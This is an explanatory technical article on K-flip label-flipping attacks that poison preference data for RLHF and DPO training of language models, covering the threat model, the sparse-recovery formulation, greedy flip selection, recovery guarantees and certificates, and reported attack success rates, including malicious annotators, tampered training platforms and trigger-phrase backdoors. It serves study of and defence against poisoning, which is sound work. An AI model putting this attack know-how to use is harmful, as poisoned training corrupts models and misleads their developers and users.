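# Recovery guarantees and certificates against K-flip data poisoning attacks

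## What is a K-flip attack, and what do recovery and certification promise?

A K-flip attack is a form of data poisoning, or tampering with the examples that a machine-learning model trains on. The attacker reverses at most K labels in an existing training set, without adding, removing or otherwise editing examples. If the labels record which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, a flip turns "A is better" into "B is better". Researchers offer two kinds of mathematical guarantee against these attacks. A recovery guarantee is a condition under which an algorithm provably returns exactly the set of flipped labels. A certificate is a computed proof that no attack using at most K flips can achieve a stated effect.

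The most developed case is preference data for language models in offline RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, with all the feedback collected in advance). *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) treats choosing which preference labels to flip as a sparse recovery problem, a known type of problem in signal processing.

### The threat model

Yang and colleagues represent an attack on a training set of n labelled examples as a vector x of n zeros and ones, with $x_i = 1$ if the attacker flips label i. The number of ones, written $\|x\|_0$, is the number of flips, and the attacker's budget requires $\|x\|_0 \le K$. The true number of flips, K*, can be smaller than K. Even at modest sizes, there are too many possible attacks to check one by one. One of their experiments has 401 examples and 10 flips, which gives about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$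 ways to choose the labels.

The attacker can make only K flips but knows the whole dataset and the features the model uses to represent it. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same kind of budget, also tested attackers with only part of the data. In simulated control tasks, the success rate fell fairly slowly as the attacker's share of the data shrank. Full knowledge is the cautious assumption for a defender, because if no choice of K flips works, an attacker who knows less cannot succeed either.

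The most obvious attacker is an annotator. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) models one who receives a prompt with two finished answers and controls only which answer is marked as preferred. The flip budget then depends on how many annotators the attacker controls. Wu and colleagues point to an open safety dataset of roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, where four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of the data. The attack could also come from the training software. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), Entezami and Naseh built a training platform that finds a user's preference pairs on a chosen topic and flips their labels before training starts. Manual screening doesn't help much in either case, because preferences are subjective and an odd label may only reflect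 unusual taste.

Injection attacks, which add new data, fall outside this threat model. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues added new preference pairs, and the reward model (the component that scores answers) came to strongly favour the planted kind of response. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), Jian and Yang added pairs with correct labels but imperceptibly altered images, and the attack reached up to 98% success with 2% of the data poisoned. A method that looks for reversed labels would find none in those pairs. A developer may not know which kind of attack to expect because, as Fu and colleagues note in *PoisonBench* (2024), the model owner usually lacks the full history of the preference data.

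Tired or careless annotators also reverse labels, but the effects of this random noise partly cancel, whereas an attacker picks flips whose effects add up. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), a later paper on defences by the same three researchers, most robust methods for preference training address random noise or shifts in the data. A guarantee against K-flip attacks has to hold for the worst possible choice of K labels.

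Attackers also differ in what they want. A targeted attacker wants a particular result, such as a model with parameters θ† or one product at the top of everyone's recommendations. An untargeted attacker wants the model to get worse. A guarantee that covers every set of K flips covers both kinds of attacker, but a certificate about one target θ† doesn't cover what K flips could do toward another target.

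### Preference pairs, Bradley–Terry and DPO

A preference example consists of a prompt s, two responses a and a′, and a label o, which is +1 if the annotator preferred a and −1 if the annotator preferred a′. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, connects such labels to numbers. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward r, and that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } a' \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

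Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward advantage of 1 gives about 0.73. Classical RLHF fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to earn high reward.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the labels directly. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the language model, or "policy", with parameters θ gives to response a, and π_ref for a frozen reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage. The margin

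$$z(\theta) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid s)}\right]$$

measures how much further the model leans toward a over a′ than the reference does. The constant β > 0, the DPO temperature, controls how tightly training ties the policy to the reference. The loss on the example is $-\log \sigma(o\,z(\theta))$, and training looks for parameters that make the total loss small. Suppose the margin is 1. With the label +1 the loss is about 0.31. Flip the label and the loss is 1.31, and training now pushes the model toward the answer that the annotator rejected.

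Training follows the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to θ, and stops where the total gradient is zero. In log-linear DPO, where the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features up to normalization, flipping label i changes the gradient by a fixed vector $v_i$, whatever the current θ. Each $v_i$ is called an atom, and the matrix V with the atoms as its columns is called the dictionary. The target gradient g† is the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, the parameters the attacker wants training to reach. For training to stop at θ†, the flips must cancel g†, so the attacker must solve $Vx = -g^\dagger$, where x is a vector of zeros and ones, with a one for each flipped label and at most K ones.

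### Sparse recovery, by hand

Sparse recovery starts from

$$y = Vx + e,$$

where y is a list of d known numbers, V is a known matrix with n columns, x is the unknown, and e is a small error. In the attack problem y is −g†. When n is larger than d there are more unknowns than equations, and if ordinary algebra finds any solution for a given error, it finds infinitely many. The way out is to assume that x is sparse, meaning that few of its entries are nonzero. The positions of those entries are the support of x. For flips, the support is the set of corrupted examples, and since every entry is 0 or 1, whoever has the support has x.

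Here is about the smallest interesting case, with three atoms in a plane and no error:

$$v_1 = (1,0), \quad v_2 = (0,1), \quad v_3 = (1,1), \quad y = (1,1).$$

The two equations are $x_1 + x_3 = 1$ and $x_2 + x_3 = 1$, and $(1-t,\ 1-t,\ t)$ solves them for every t. Requiring each entry to be 0 or 1 leaves two solutions, (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), so flipping labels 1 and 2 has exactly the same total effect as flipping label 3. A sparsity limit of one flip rules out (1,1,0), which means the attacker flipped label 3. With a budget of two flips, both solutions remain possible, and no method can determine which labels the attacker flipped.

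But $v_3$ points partly the same way as $v_1$ and $v_2$. Mutual coherence, written μ, measures this overlap as the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. The cosine is 0 for $v_1$ and $v_2$, and $1/(1 \cdot \sqrt{2}) \approx 0.71$ for $v_3$ with either of them, so μ ≈ 0.71. If two atoms were identical, μ would be 1 and a flip of one could not be told from a flip of the other. Atoms at right angles to each other give μ = 0 and avoid this confusion, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d such atoms.

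In between, a short argument shows how much sparsity a given μ can support. Rescale the columns to length 1, which changes the sizes of the nonzero entries of x but not their positions. Now suppose two different vectors, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same y. Their difference h has at most 2k nonzero entries and satisfies Vh = 0. Let $h_i$ be its largest entry in absolute value, and take the inner product of Vh = 0 with $v_i$:

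$$h_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} h_j \langle v_i, v_j \rangle, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |h_i| \le (2k-1)\,\mu\,|h_i|.$$

Since $h_i$ isn't zero, this is impossible when $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$. Below that threshold, at most one vector with k or fewer nonzero entries can explain y. The example is consistent with this. For k = 1, the condition is μ < 1, which holds. For k = 2, it is μ < 1/3, which fails, and the example has two explanations.

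The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary with higher coherence may still have a unique answer. Uniqueness rules out a second answer but doesn't provide a way to find the first. Yang and colleagues note that even deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general (no known method is fast on every instance).

### Recovery and certification are different promises

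Neither a recovery guarantee nor a certificate implies the other, and two tiny dictionaries are enough to show this.

Suppose we keep only $v_1 = (1,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,1)$, the attacker needs $y = (1,1)$, and two flips are allowed. Anyone who has $y$ can see that both labels changed, so recovery is perfect. But the attack works, so no valid certificate against it can exist.

Now suppose there are two copies of (1,0), the target is y = (3,0), and the attacker can again flip up to two labels. If the attacker flips only one, no one can tell which, so recovery is impossible. But two flips move the gradient by at most 2, and reaching the target requires moving it by 3. This calculation is a certificate because it proves, without identifying any flipped labels, that no attack within the budget can reach the target.

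The recovery guarantee applies only to someone who has y. The attacker has it, having chosen the target and seen the clean data. A defender normally knows neither the target nor the clean data. In the defence paper, Yang and colleagues give the defender only the possibly corrupted dataset and an upper bound on K. So a theorem that an algorithm recovers the flips from y mainly describes how well an attacker can plan. Using it to clean data requires a substitute for y.

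The certificates of Yang and colleagues concern one effect, bringing the training gradient at θ† to within a tolerance ε of zero. Certificates for classifiers usually give a certified radius, the number of flips up to which one prediction provably stays the same. Certificates are one-sided, so if the computation fails to produce a proof, an attack may or may not exist.

### How many flips do real attacks need?

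Any guarantee holds only up to some K, so its usefulness depends on how many flips an attacker needs in practice. Measurements of that number vary a great deal. For language models trained with DPO, the most cited are in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). The table compares that paper's result for plain flips with other measurements. Wu and colleagues count an attack on a reward model as successful if the trained model scores a chosen outcome at least as high as the alternatives.

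| Experiment | Labels flipped | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: reward model for harmless answers, from LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% success |
| The same, after RLHF on the poisoned reward model | 1% and 5% | model picks the target response 93% and 99% of the time |
| The same team: product recommendation, neural network | 1% and 5% | 60–70% and 100% success |
| The same team: Hopper, a simulated robot | 5% and 10% | over 60% and about 90% success |
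| The same team: Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% success |
| Kusaka and colleagues: DPO on three language models | 5% | answers 25% to 163% longer |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues: DPO on Mistral 7B | 25%, well chosen | about as harmful as 50% at random |

In a dataset of 30,000 pairs, 0.3% is about 90 labels. The attack is simple. To promote a response, it flips the pairs whose losing answer most resembles that response. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the data, in which many comparisons involve identical or nearly identical answers, so a few flips cover everything close to the target. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost, and the control tasks show that not every task is this vulnerable. Still, the three existing defences they tried on the language-model case had no significant effect, and accuracy on test data barely changed, so the usual quality check would have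 missed the attack. Entezami and Naseh similarly found that flipping half of the hate-speech pairs only lowered the accuracy of a reward model built on the small language model GPT-2 from 66.65% to 66.00%.

Pathmanathan and colleagues' better-known result is that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, is enough to elicit harmful answers. They reported a much smaller number here than the one in the table, but this attack also adds a trigger phrase to the poisoned prompts, which makes it a backdoor attack and not a strict K-flip attack. The models were far harder to corrupt with flips alone. The benefit of choosing carefully which pairs to poison does carry over to K-flip attacks. In the backdoor experiments on Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. Poisoning the 0.5% of pairs that a cleanly trained model was most confident about gave a rating of 3.42, while random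 poisoning needed 4% to reach 3.43. Treating an attack as random noise could therefore overestimate the number of poisoned pairs it needs by a factor of roughly eight.

The size of the attacker's goal matters too. Promoting one response is a narrow goal, whereas Yang and colleagues tried to move an entire policy to the opposite side of its starting point. They allowed the attacker 48,000 flips out of 160,000, or 30%. In parameter distance, training ended about 30.7 units from the clean solution, while the target was 40.3 units from it. They present the 30% as a severe stress test, not a guess about real attackers.

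A known attack can also use more flips than it needs. Kusaka and colleagues took the label flips that had produced longer answers and used linear programming to look for a smaller set with the same effect on the reward model. On the two larger datasets, they needed between 8% and 30% fewer flips, and the answers stayed longer than normal, though in one case the increase fell by half, from 55% to 27%. On a third dataset, which had fewer examples than the models had features, they could not reduce the number of flips. The reduction is possible because, when examples far outnumber features, many different label patterns lead to the same trained reward model. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of three atoms in the plane, but with up to 160,800 labels.

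## Why does flipping a preference label shift the gradient by a fixed vector?

Flipping a label changes the loss on that example by exactly the margin. For any margin z, the losses before and after the flip are $\log(1+e^{-z})$ and $\log(1+e^{z})$, and the second minus the first is z. In the earlier example with a margin of 1, the loss went from 0.31 to 1.31. In log-linear DPO, the margin is a linear function of the parameters, so its gradient is the same everywhere. The flip therefore shifts the gradient of the loss by the same vector throughout training. Yang and colleagues prove this as a theorem and build their attacks on it.

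### The derivation, line by line

A log-linear policy gives each response a fixed feature vector ψ(s,a) of length at most 1, such as an embedding from a frozen language model, and sets

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \theta^\top\psi(s,a) - A_\theta(s), \qquad A_\theta(s) = \log\sum_{b} e^{\theta^\top\psi(s,b)}.$$

The sum runs over every possible response b to the prompt s. The term A_θ(s) is the same for a and a′, so it cancels when the margin subtracts one log-probability from the other. Suppose the reference policy has the same form, with parameters θ_ref, and write $\Delta\psi_i = \psi(s_i,a_i) - \psi(s_i,a_i')$ for the difference between the two responses' features. The margin of pair i is then

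$$z_i(\theta) = \beta\,\Delta\psi_i^\top(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}),$$

and its loss is $\log(1+\exp(-o_i z_i(\theta)))$. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Differentiating gives the gradient with the original label, and replacing $o_i$ by $-o_i$ gives the gradient after the flip:

$$g_i(\theta) = -o_i\beta\,\sigma(-o_i z_i(\theta))\,\Delta\psi_i, \qquad \tilde g_i(\theta) = o_i\beta\,\sigma(o_i z_i(\theta))\,\Delta\psi_i.$$

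Both depend on θ through the sigmoid. Their difference is

$$\tilde g_i(\theta) - g_i(\theta) = o_i\beta\,\big[\sigma(o_i z_i(\theta)) + \sigma(-o_i z_i(\theta))\big]\,\Delta\psi_i = o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i = v_i.$$

The bracket equals 1 because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1 for every t. In the Bradley–Terry model, the two terms are the probabilities that a beats a′ and that a′ beats a. The reference policy doesn't have to be log-linear. In the defence paper, Yang and colleagues treat its contribution to the margin as a constant offset, whose gradient is zero.

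Take a pair with ψ(s,a) = (1,0) and ψ(s,a′) = (0,1), so Δψ = (1,−1). Let β = 0.5, θ_ref = (0,0) and the label be +1. The table gives the gradients at two parameter values.

| | θ = (0, 0) | θ = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient with the original label | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.06, 0.06) |
| Gradient with the flipped label | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.44, −0.44) |
| Difference | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

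At the second value, the model already gives the original label a high probability, so the gradient is small with that label and large with the flipped one. The difference between the two gradients is the same in both columns.

Other losses share this property. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) studies losses ℓ for which ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) is linear in z. It shows that when a linear model is trained with such a loss, the total loss splits into a part that ignores the labels and a part that depends on them only through one vector, the average of label times features. Flipping a label moves that vector by a fixed amount. The square loss (1 − z)² is one such loss, since a flip changes it by 4z. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), used in support vector machines, is not, because a flip changes it by 2z when z is between −1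 and 1 but by 1 + z when z is above 1. The effect of a flip therefore depends on how well the model already fits the example.

### From one flip to a whole attack

The training objective that Yang and colleagues analyse adds a quadratic penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ with λ > 0, to the sum of the losses. Flips don't affect the penalty. So if x marks the flipped labels and L(θ; x) is the resulting objective, then at every θ

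$$\nabla L(\theta; x) = \nabla L(\theta; 0) + Vx.$$

At the attacker's target θ†, the clean gradient is g† and the attacked gradient is g† + Vx. If training ends at θ†, the attacked gradient there must be zero, because a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum. The converse needs strong convexity, which means that the objective curves upward by at least some amount m > 0 in every direction. A strongly convex function has zero slope only at its minimum, so the attacked optimum equals the target exactly when $Vx = -g^\dagger$.

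That equation uses only the atoms at θ†, but it is still useful that the atoms are the same at every other θ. An attacker can compute V once and try many targets, because changing the target changes only g†. A defender whose data may already be corrupted can also compute the atoms' lengths, because a flip reverses an atom without changing its length.

A one-parameter example illustrates the reduction. Suppose ten pairs each have Δψ = 1 and a label of +1, with β = 1, θ_ref = 0 and λ = 1. The clean gradient is θ − 10σ(−θ), which is zero at θ ≈ 1.63, where the model picks response a over response b 84% of the time. Every atom equals 1, so each flip adds 1 to the gradient. To make the model indifferent, the attacker chooses θ† = 0, where the clean gradient is g† = −5, and flips any five labels to cancel it. To make the model pick response a only 27% of the time, the attacker chooses θ† = −1,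 where g† = −8.31. No whole number of flips adds up to 8.31, so no exact attack on that target exists.

### Why finding the fewest flips is hard

Finding the fewest flips that satisfy Vx = −g† is a binary sparse approximation problem: each entry of x is 0 or 1 because the attacker can use each atom only once. Even deciding whether any solution exists is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues do not prove this, but it follows from a short argument.

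Let the target be the reference policy itself, θ† = θ_ref. Every margin is then zero, every sigmoid is ½, and the penalty contributes nothing, so

$$g^\dagger = -\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n v_i.$$

The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose atoms add up to exactly half the total of all the atoms. With a single feature, the atoms can be any list of positive numbers, up to a common scale, so the attacker must determine whether the list splits into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. A fast method that works for every flip problem would also solve partition. So would a fast method for finding the fewest flips, because it would have to report when no set of flips works.

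NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and some instances are easy. With ten identical atoms, the attacker only has to count how many flips are needed, and when the atoms point in sufficiently different directions, a simple greedy search provably finds the right flips.

A target close to the clean solution can be unreachable even though its g† is usually small. With n labels, Vx can take at most $2^n$ values, and −g† may fall between them, as 8.31 did. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by choosing the flips first and defining the target gradient as the one those flips cancel, so an exact solution always exists.

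### How a leftover gradient becomes a policy error

A real attacker usually chooses the target first and has to accept a residual, the part of g† that the flips fail to cancel. In the defence paper, Yang and colleagues aimed a greedy attack at the mirror image of the clean solution on three preference datasets, each with 6,000 training pairs. Flipping 5% of the labels left a residual 67% to 70% as long as g†. Flipping 30% reduced this to between 10% and 17%.

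Strong convexity turns a bound on the residual into a bound on the parameters. Let θ̂ be the parameters that training on the flipped data reaches, and let the residual $\|Vx + g^\dagger\|$ be at most ε. Strong convexity with constant m gives

$$m\,\|\theta^\dagger - \hat\theta\|^2 \le \big\langle \nabla L(\theta^\dagger;x) - \nabla L(\hat\theta;x),\ \theta^\dagger - \hat\theta\big\rangle.$$

The second gradient is zero because θ̂ is the minimum, and the first is the residual vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon\,\|\theta^\dagger-\hat\theta\|$. Dividing through gives

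$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\dagger\| \le \varepsilon/m.$$

In the ten-pair example, eight flips aimed at θ† = −1 leave a residual of 0.31. The penalty alone guarantees m ≥ 1, so the trained parameter must lie within 0.31 of the target. Training ends at about −0.90, where the model picks *a* 29% of the time, compared with 27% at the target.

What the attacker cares about is the policy. Yang and colleagues measure policy error by adding up the absolute differences between the two policies' response probabilities for each prompt and averaging over prompts, which gives a number between 0 and 2. Their condition for a small policy error uses two nearly identical epsilons, one for the gradient and one for the policy, and is easy to misread as comparing a number with a fraction of itself. With ε for the gradient residual and δ for the permitted policy error, it is

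$$\varepsilon \le \frac{m\,\delta}{2\sqrt d},$$

where d is the number of features.

The factor 2√d comes from a lemma in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), which studies attackers who add preference pairs. The lemma's proof doesn't use the √d and shows that the policy error is at most twice the parameter error, so ε ≤ mδ/2 is enough. This can be improved further. In the defence paper, Yang and colleagues bound the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, by half the squared parameter distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the summed absolute difference between the distributions by the square root of twice the KL divergence. Together, these bounds show that the policy error is at most the parameter error, so ε ≤ mδ is enough. With the 768 features in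 one of the May paper's experiments, the published condition is about 55 times stricter than necessary.

A large residual at θ† doesn't show that the policy is far from the attacker's goal, because very different parameters can give almost the same policy. In the ten-pair example, θ = 10 and θ = 20 both make the model pick a with probability above 99.99%. Nika and colleagues also give a converse, but its constant is a minimum over all parameter values and shrinks toward zero for saturated policies like these, so the converse needs a bounded set of parameters.

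Everything also depends on m. A flip adds a linear function to the loss, and linear functions have no curvature, so the attacker cannot change the curvature at any given θ. What is left comes from the data and from the penalty:

$$\nabla^2 L(\theta;x) = \beta^2\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(z_i(\theta))\,\sigma(-z_i(\theta))\,\Delta\psi_i\Delta\psi_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

The product of sigmoids approaches zero as a margin grows, so only λ guarantees curvature everywhere. Standard DPO has no λ penalty. In the ten-pair example with λ = 0, the clean loss keeps falling as θ grows and has no minimum. For standard DPO, Yang and colleagues assume in the defence paper that training stays within a bounded region, where the sigmoids can't get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and that the feature differences cover every direction in which training moves. Even with a penalty, the bound can be loose. Their regularized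 runs use λ = 0.001 on the average loss, so if the data contributed little curvature, the bound on the parameter error could be up to 1,000 times the average-gradient residual.

The May paper also checks the effect on policies by retraining. With seven flips among 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, Yang and colleagues found a distance of about 0.224 between the clean and attacked policies, which shows that seven flips can move a small model noticeably. Policies trained on the flips that an attack recovered were only about 0.012 from policies trained on the true flips. But this distance barely changed in settings where the attack failed to find the true flips, so a small distance doesn't mean that the attack found the right labels.

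### Reward models

If the reward model in classical RLHF is linear in the features, $r_\phi(s,a) = \phi^\top\psi(s,a)$, the same calculation shows that flipping label i shifts the loss gradient by $o_i\Delta\psi_i$, whatever the value of φ. This is the same shift as in DPO, without the factor β. An attacker can therefore target a chosen reward function by solving the same sparse recovery problem.

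But Yang and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only the reward. A second stage of training turns the reward into a policy, and the result depends on the optimizer, the kind of policy and the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference. The guarantee extends to the policy in one ideal case, where the second stage finds the exact optimum over all policies. That optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp(r_\phi(s,a)/\beta)$. If the reference is log-linear, the optimum is too, with parameters θ_ref + φ/β, so an error in φ becomes an error 1/β times as large in the policy parameters. Real reinforcement learning doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and the theorem doesn't cover how far it falls short.

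### Neural policies

For any differentiable policy, Yang and colleagues show that a flip shifts the gradient by

$$v_i(\theta) = o_i\,\nabla z_i(\theta),$$

where $z_i(\theta)$ is again the margin of pair i. This is exact, because the sigmoids still add up to one. But the margin is no longer a straight-line function of θ, so its slope changes with θ and each parameter value has its own dictionary. Computing one also takes a separate gradient calculation through the network for every example.

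Ordinary language models fall into this category even when training changes only the final layer. They produce a response one token at a time, and each token's probability has a normalizing sum that depends on the text so far. Once two responses diverge, these sums differ and no longer cancel in the margin. The log-linear theory instead describes a model that scores whole responses from fixed features.

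An attacker can still compute the atoms at θ† and solve Vx = −g† there. The solution makes the gradient zero at θ†, but training may not end there. Suppose there is a single pair with label +1, no penalty, and a margin of θ² instead of a multiple of θ. A flip shifts the gradient by 2θ, which is 2 at θ = 1 and 6 at θ = 3. At θ† = 0 the clean gradient is already zero, so the attacker's equation holds with no flips. But the loss $\log(1+e^{-\theta^2})$ has its maximum at θ = 0, so training moves away from there after the slightest disturbance. The bound on parameter error also fails, because without strong convexity a small gradient at θ† does not guarantee that training stops nearby.

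There is still little evidence on whether the local version works anyway. In a preliminary study in the October 2026 defence paper, Yang and colleagues trained a small nonlinear policy on 6,000 pairs from the Stanford dataset. The policy reduced frozen embeddings to 32 numbers and passed them through one hidden layer of eight units, with 272 trainable parameters in total. The attacker's target was the same network trained with every label reversed. Using the exact atoms at that target, a greedy search chose 1,800 flips, or 30% of the labels. The residual averaged only 9.7% of the target gradient over three runs.

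Training on the flipped data produced a policy with a KL divergence of 0.213 from the clean policy, measured over 100 candidate responses to each of 500 prompts. So flips chosen from a local dictionary can substantially change a nonlinear policy. But the equation is supposed to produce the attacker's target, and this divergence doesn't measure how close the policy came to it.

The same study gives indirect evidence about how much the atoms change during training. The defences it tests remove or downweight the pairs with the longest atoms, normally measured once, before training. The 30% of pairs with the longest atoms at the start included 40.9% of the attacked pairs. When Yang and colleagues recomputed the lengths every 500 steps, that share rose to between 41.5% and 45.8% by the end, depending on the defence, and the KL divergence from the clean policy fell by 1% to 8%. The initial lengths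 were therefore a fair guide in this network, but its features were frozen, whereas a full language model's features change during training. Wu and colleagues found that flip attacks do work on full language models, but their attack did not solve for a target gradient.

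## When does greedy search find exactly the right flips?

Greedy search picks flips one at a time. In each round it takes the atom that best matches what is left of the attacker's target, and it never undoes a choice. If the atoms point in sufficiently different directions, it provably finds exactly the K* true flips. For atoms of equal length and a target that the flips reach exactly, the guarantee requires the mutual coherence μ to be below 1/(2K* − 1). This condition is strict. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues on real preferences, it held for only one or two flips, and for a dataset of 160,000 pairs with 384 features it cannot hold for more than ten.

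### Binary matching pursuit

Wen and Li introduced binary matching pursuit in 2021 to recover sparse vectors whose nonzero entries all equal 1. Yang and colleagues adapted it to label flips, where the atoms have different lengths. The inputs are the dictionary V, the target y = −g†, the budget K and a tolerance ε. The residual r starts out equal to y, and each round has three steps:

1. For every unused atom, compute the normalized correlation $|\langle v_i, r\rangle| / \|v_i\|$.
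2. Mark the label with the largest value as flipped.
3. Subtract its whole atom from r.

The search stops after K rounds, or sooner if the length of r drops to ε or below. Step 1 divides by the atom's length so that an atom isn't chosen just because it is long. Step 3 subtracts the atom at its original length, because a label is either flipped or not.

Suppose the atoms are $v_1 = (1,0,0)$, $v_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $v_3 = (0.2, 0.2, 0.96)$, and the attacker's target is $y = (1,1,0)$, which flipping labels 1 and 2 reaches exactly. The atoms' correlations with $y$ are 1, 1 and 0.4. The search breaks the tie by picking label 1, which leaves a residual of $(0,1,0)$. The remaining atoms' correlations with this residual are 1 and 0.2, so the search picks label 2, and the residual becomes zero.

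Greedy search is fast because each round needs only one inner product per atom. In a test with 50 preference pairs and seven flips, it found all seven in about 0.14 milliseconds, while a lattice method took 0.69 seconds.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, a better-known relative, also picks atoms by their correlation with the residual. *A\* Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Karahanoglu and Erdogan, 2010) describes how the method then refits the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares and computes a new residual from the fit. Refitting can correct a mistake. If the third atom above were (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), its correlation with the target would be 1.2, and both methods would wrongly pick it first. Orthogonal matching pursuit would then pick the other two atoms, and its last refit would give them coefficients of 1 and the wrong atom a coefficient of 0. Binary matching pursuit would already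 have subtracted the whole wrong atom and could not undo the subtraction.

Despite this, subtracting whole atoms often works better. Liu and Li (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Recovery Algorithms for Ternary Sparse Signals*, tested a version for vectors whose nonzero entries are 1 or −1. The vectors had 512 entries, 2 to 80 of them nonzero, and the algorithms used 256 measurements. Over 500 tests per setting, the whole-atom version succeeded more often than orthogonal matching pursuit. It also ran faster, because it solves no least-squares problems. Wen (2025), in *Binary Least Squares*, points out that nonzero entries of equal size are the worst case for orthogonal matching pursuit. When one entry is much larger than the rest, its atom stands out in the residual and is easier to find.

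### The guarantee and its proof

Let b and B be the lengths of the shortest and longest atoms. Let e = y − Vx* be the error that remains after the true flips, with length at most ε. Yang and colleagues prove that the search picks a true flip in each of the first K* rounds, and therefore returns exactly the right support, if

$$\mu < \frac{b}{(2K^*-1)B} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{b-(2K^*-1)\mu B}{2}.$$

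With b = B = 1, these are Wen and Li's original conditions.

The proof compares true and wrong atoms in one round. Write $u_i = v_i/\|v_i\|$ for the direction of atom i. Suppose that every pick so far was right and that a set R of k true flips remains. The search has subtracted the other true atoms whole, so

$$r = \sum_{j \in R} v_j + e.$$

For a true flip i in R, the atom itself contributes at least b to its correlation with r. Each of the other k − 1 atoms can cancel at most μB of this, and the error can cancel at most ε:

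$$|\langle u_i, r\rangle| \ge b - (k-1)\mu B - \varepsilon.$$

A wrong atom is not part of r, so its correlation comes only from overlaps and error:

$$|\langle u_i, r\rangle| \le k\mu B + \varepsilon.$$

The search picks a true flip if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, which means $b - (2k-1)\mu B > 2\varepsilon$. The gap widens as k falls, so this is hardest to satisfy in the first round, when k = K*, and there it is the theorem's condition. The search can't stop too early, because while true flips remain, their correlations with the residual exceed ε, and the residual is at least as long as any of its correlations. After K* rounds only e is left in the residual, and the search stops.

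When the atoms have length 1 and there is no error, the lower bound is 1 − (K* − 1)μ and the upper bound is K*μ. The two bounds are equal at μ = 1/3 for two flips, where both are 2/3, and at μ = 1/5 for three flips.

This is the same threshold below which at most one set of K* flips can explain the target. At the threshold itself, uniqueness can fail. Take the four directions

$$(1,1,1), \quad (1,-1,-1), \quad (1,-1,1), \quad (1,1,-1),$$

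each divided by √3. Every pair has a cosine of 1/3 or −1/3, so μ = 1/3. The first two atoms add up to (2,0,0)/√3, and so do the last two, so no method can tell which two labels the attacker flipped. Liu and Li prove a general version for entries of 1 and −1. For flips, one can take the 2K* corners of a regular simplex, which add up to zero, and reverse half of them.

For equal-length atoms, then, no algorithm can have a better guarantee that depends on μ alone, even if it refits. *Learning the Mathematical Property for Designing Low Mutual Coherence Binary Sensing Matrices* (Rekha, Singh and Neogy, 2026) gives the classical condition for orthogonal matching pursuit as k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, which is the same threshold rearranged.

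### How the search fails

Shortening the third atom to length 1 in the earlier example of three atoms in a plane gives the atoms (1,0), (0,1) and (0.707, 0.707), with the target (1,1). Now only flips 1 and 2 together reach the target exactly. The coherence is 0.707, well above the limit of 1/3 for two flips.

| Round | Residual before the pick | Correlations of unused atoms | Pick | Length of residual afterwards |
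|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.41 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 2 | (0.29, 0.29) | 0.29, 0.29 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.29) | 0.29 | 2 | 1.00 |

Atom 3 overlaps with both true atoms, and greedy search picks it over either of them in the first round. No set that includes atom 3 adds up to (1,1), so the search can't recover the true flips, whatever its budget. Orthogonal matching pursuit also fails, because its first refit gives atom 3 a coefficient of 1.41. This makes the residual zero, so it stops with a solution that fits exactly but would require flipping a label 1.41 times, which is impossible.

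The greedy mistake matters only if the goal is to identify the true flips. An attacker might not mind it, because the wrong flip cancels 71% of the target by itself. With a tolerance of 0.42, that would count as a successful attack, and it uses one flip where the "true" solution needs two.

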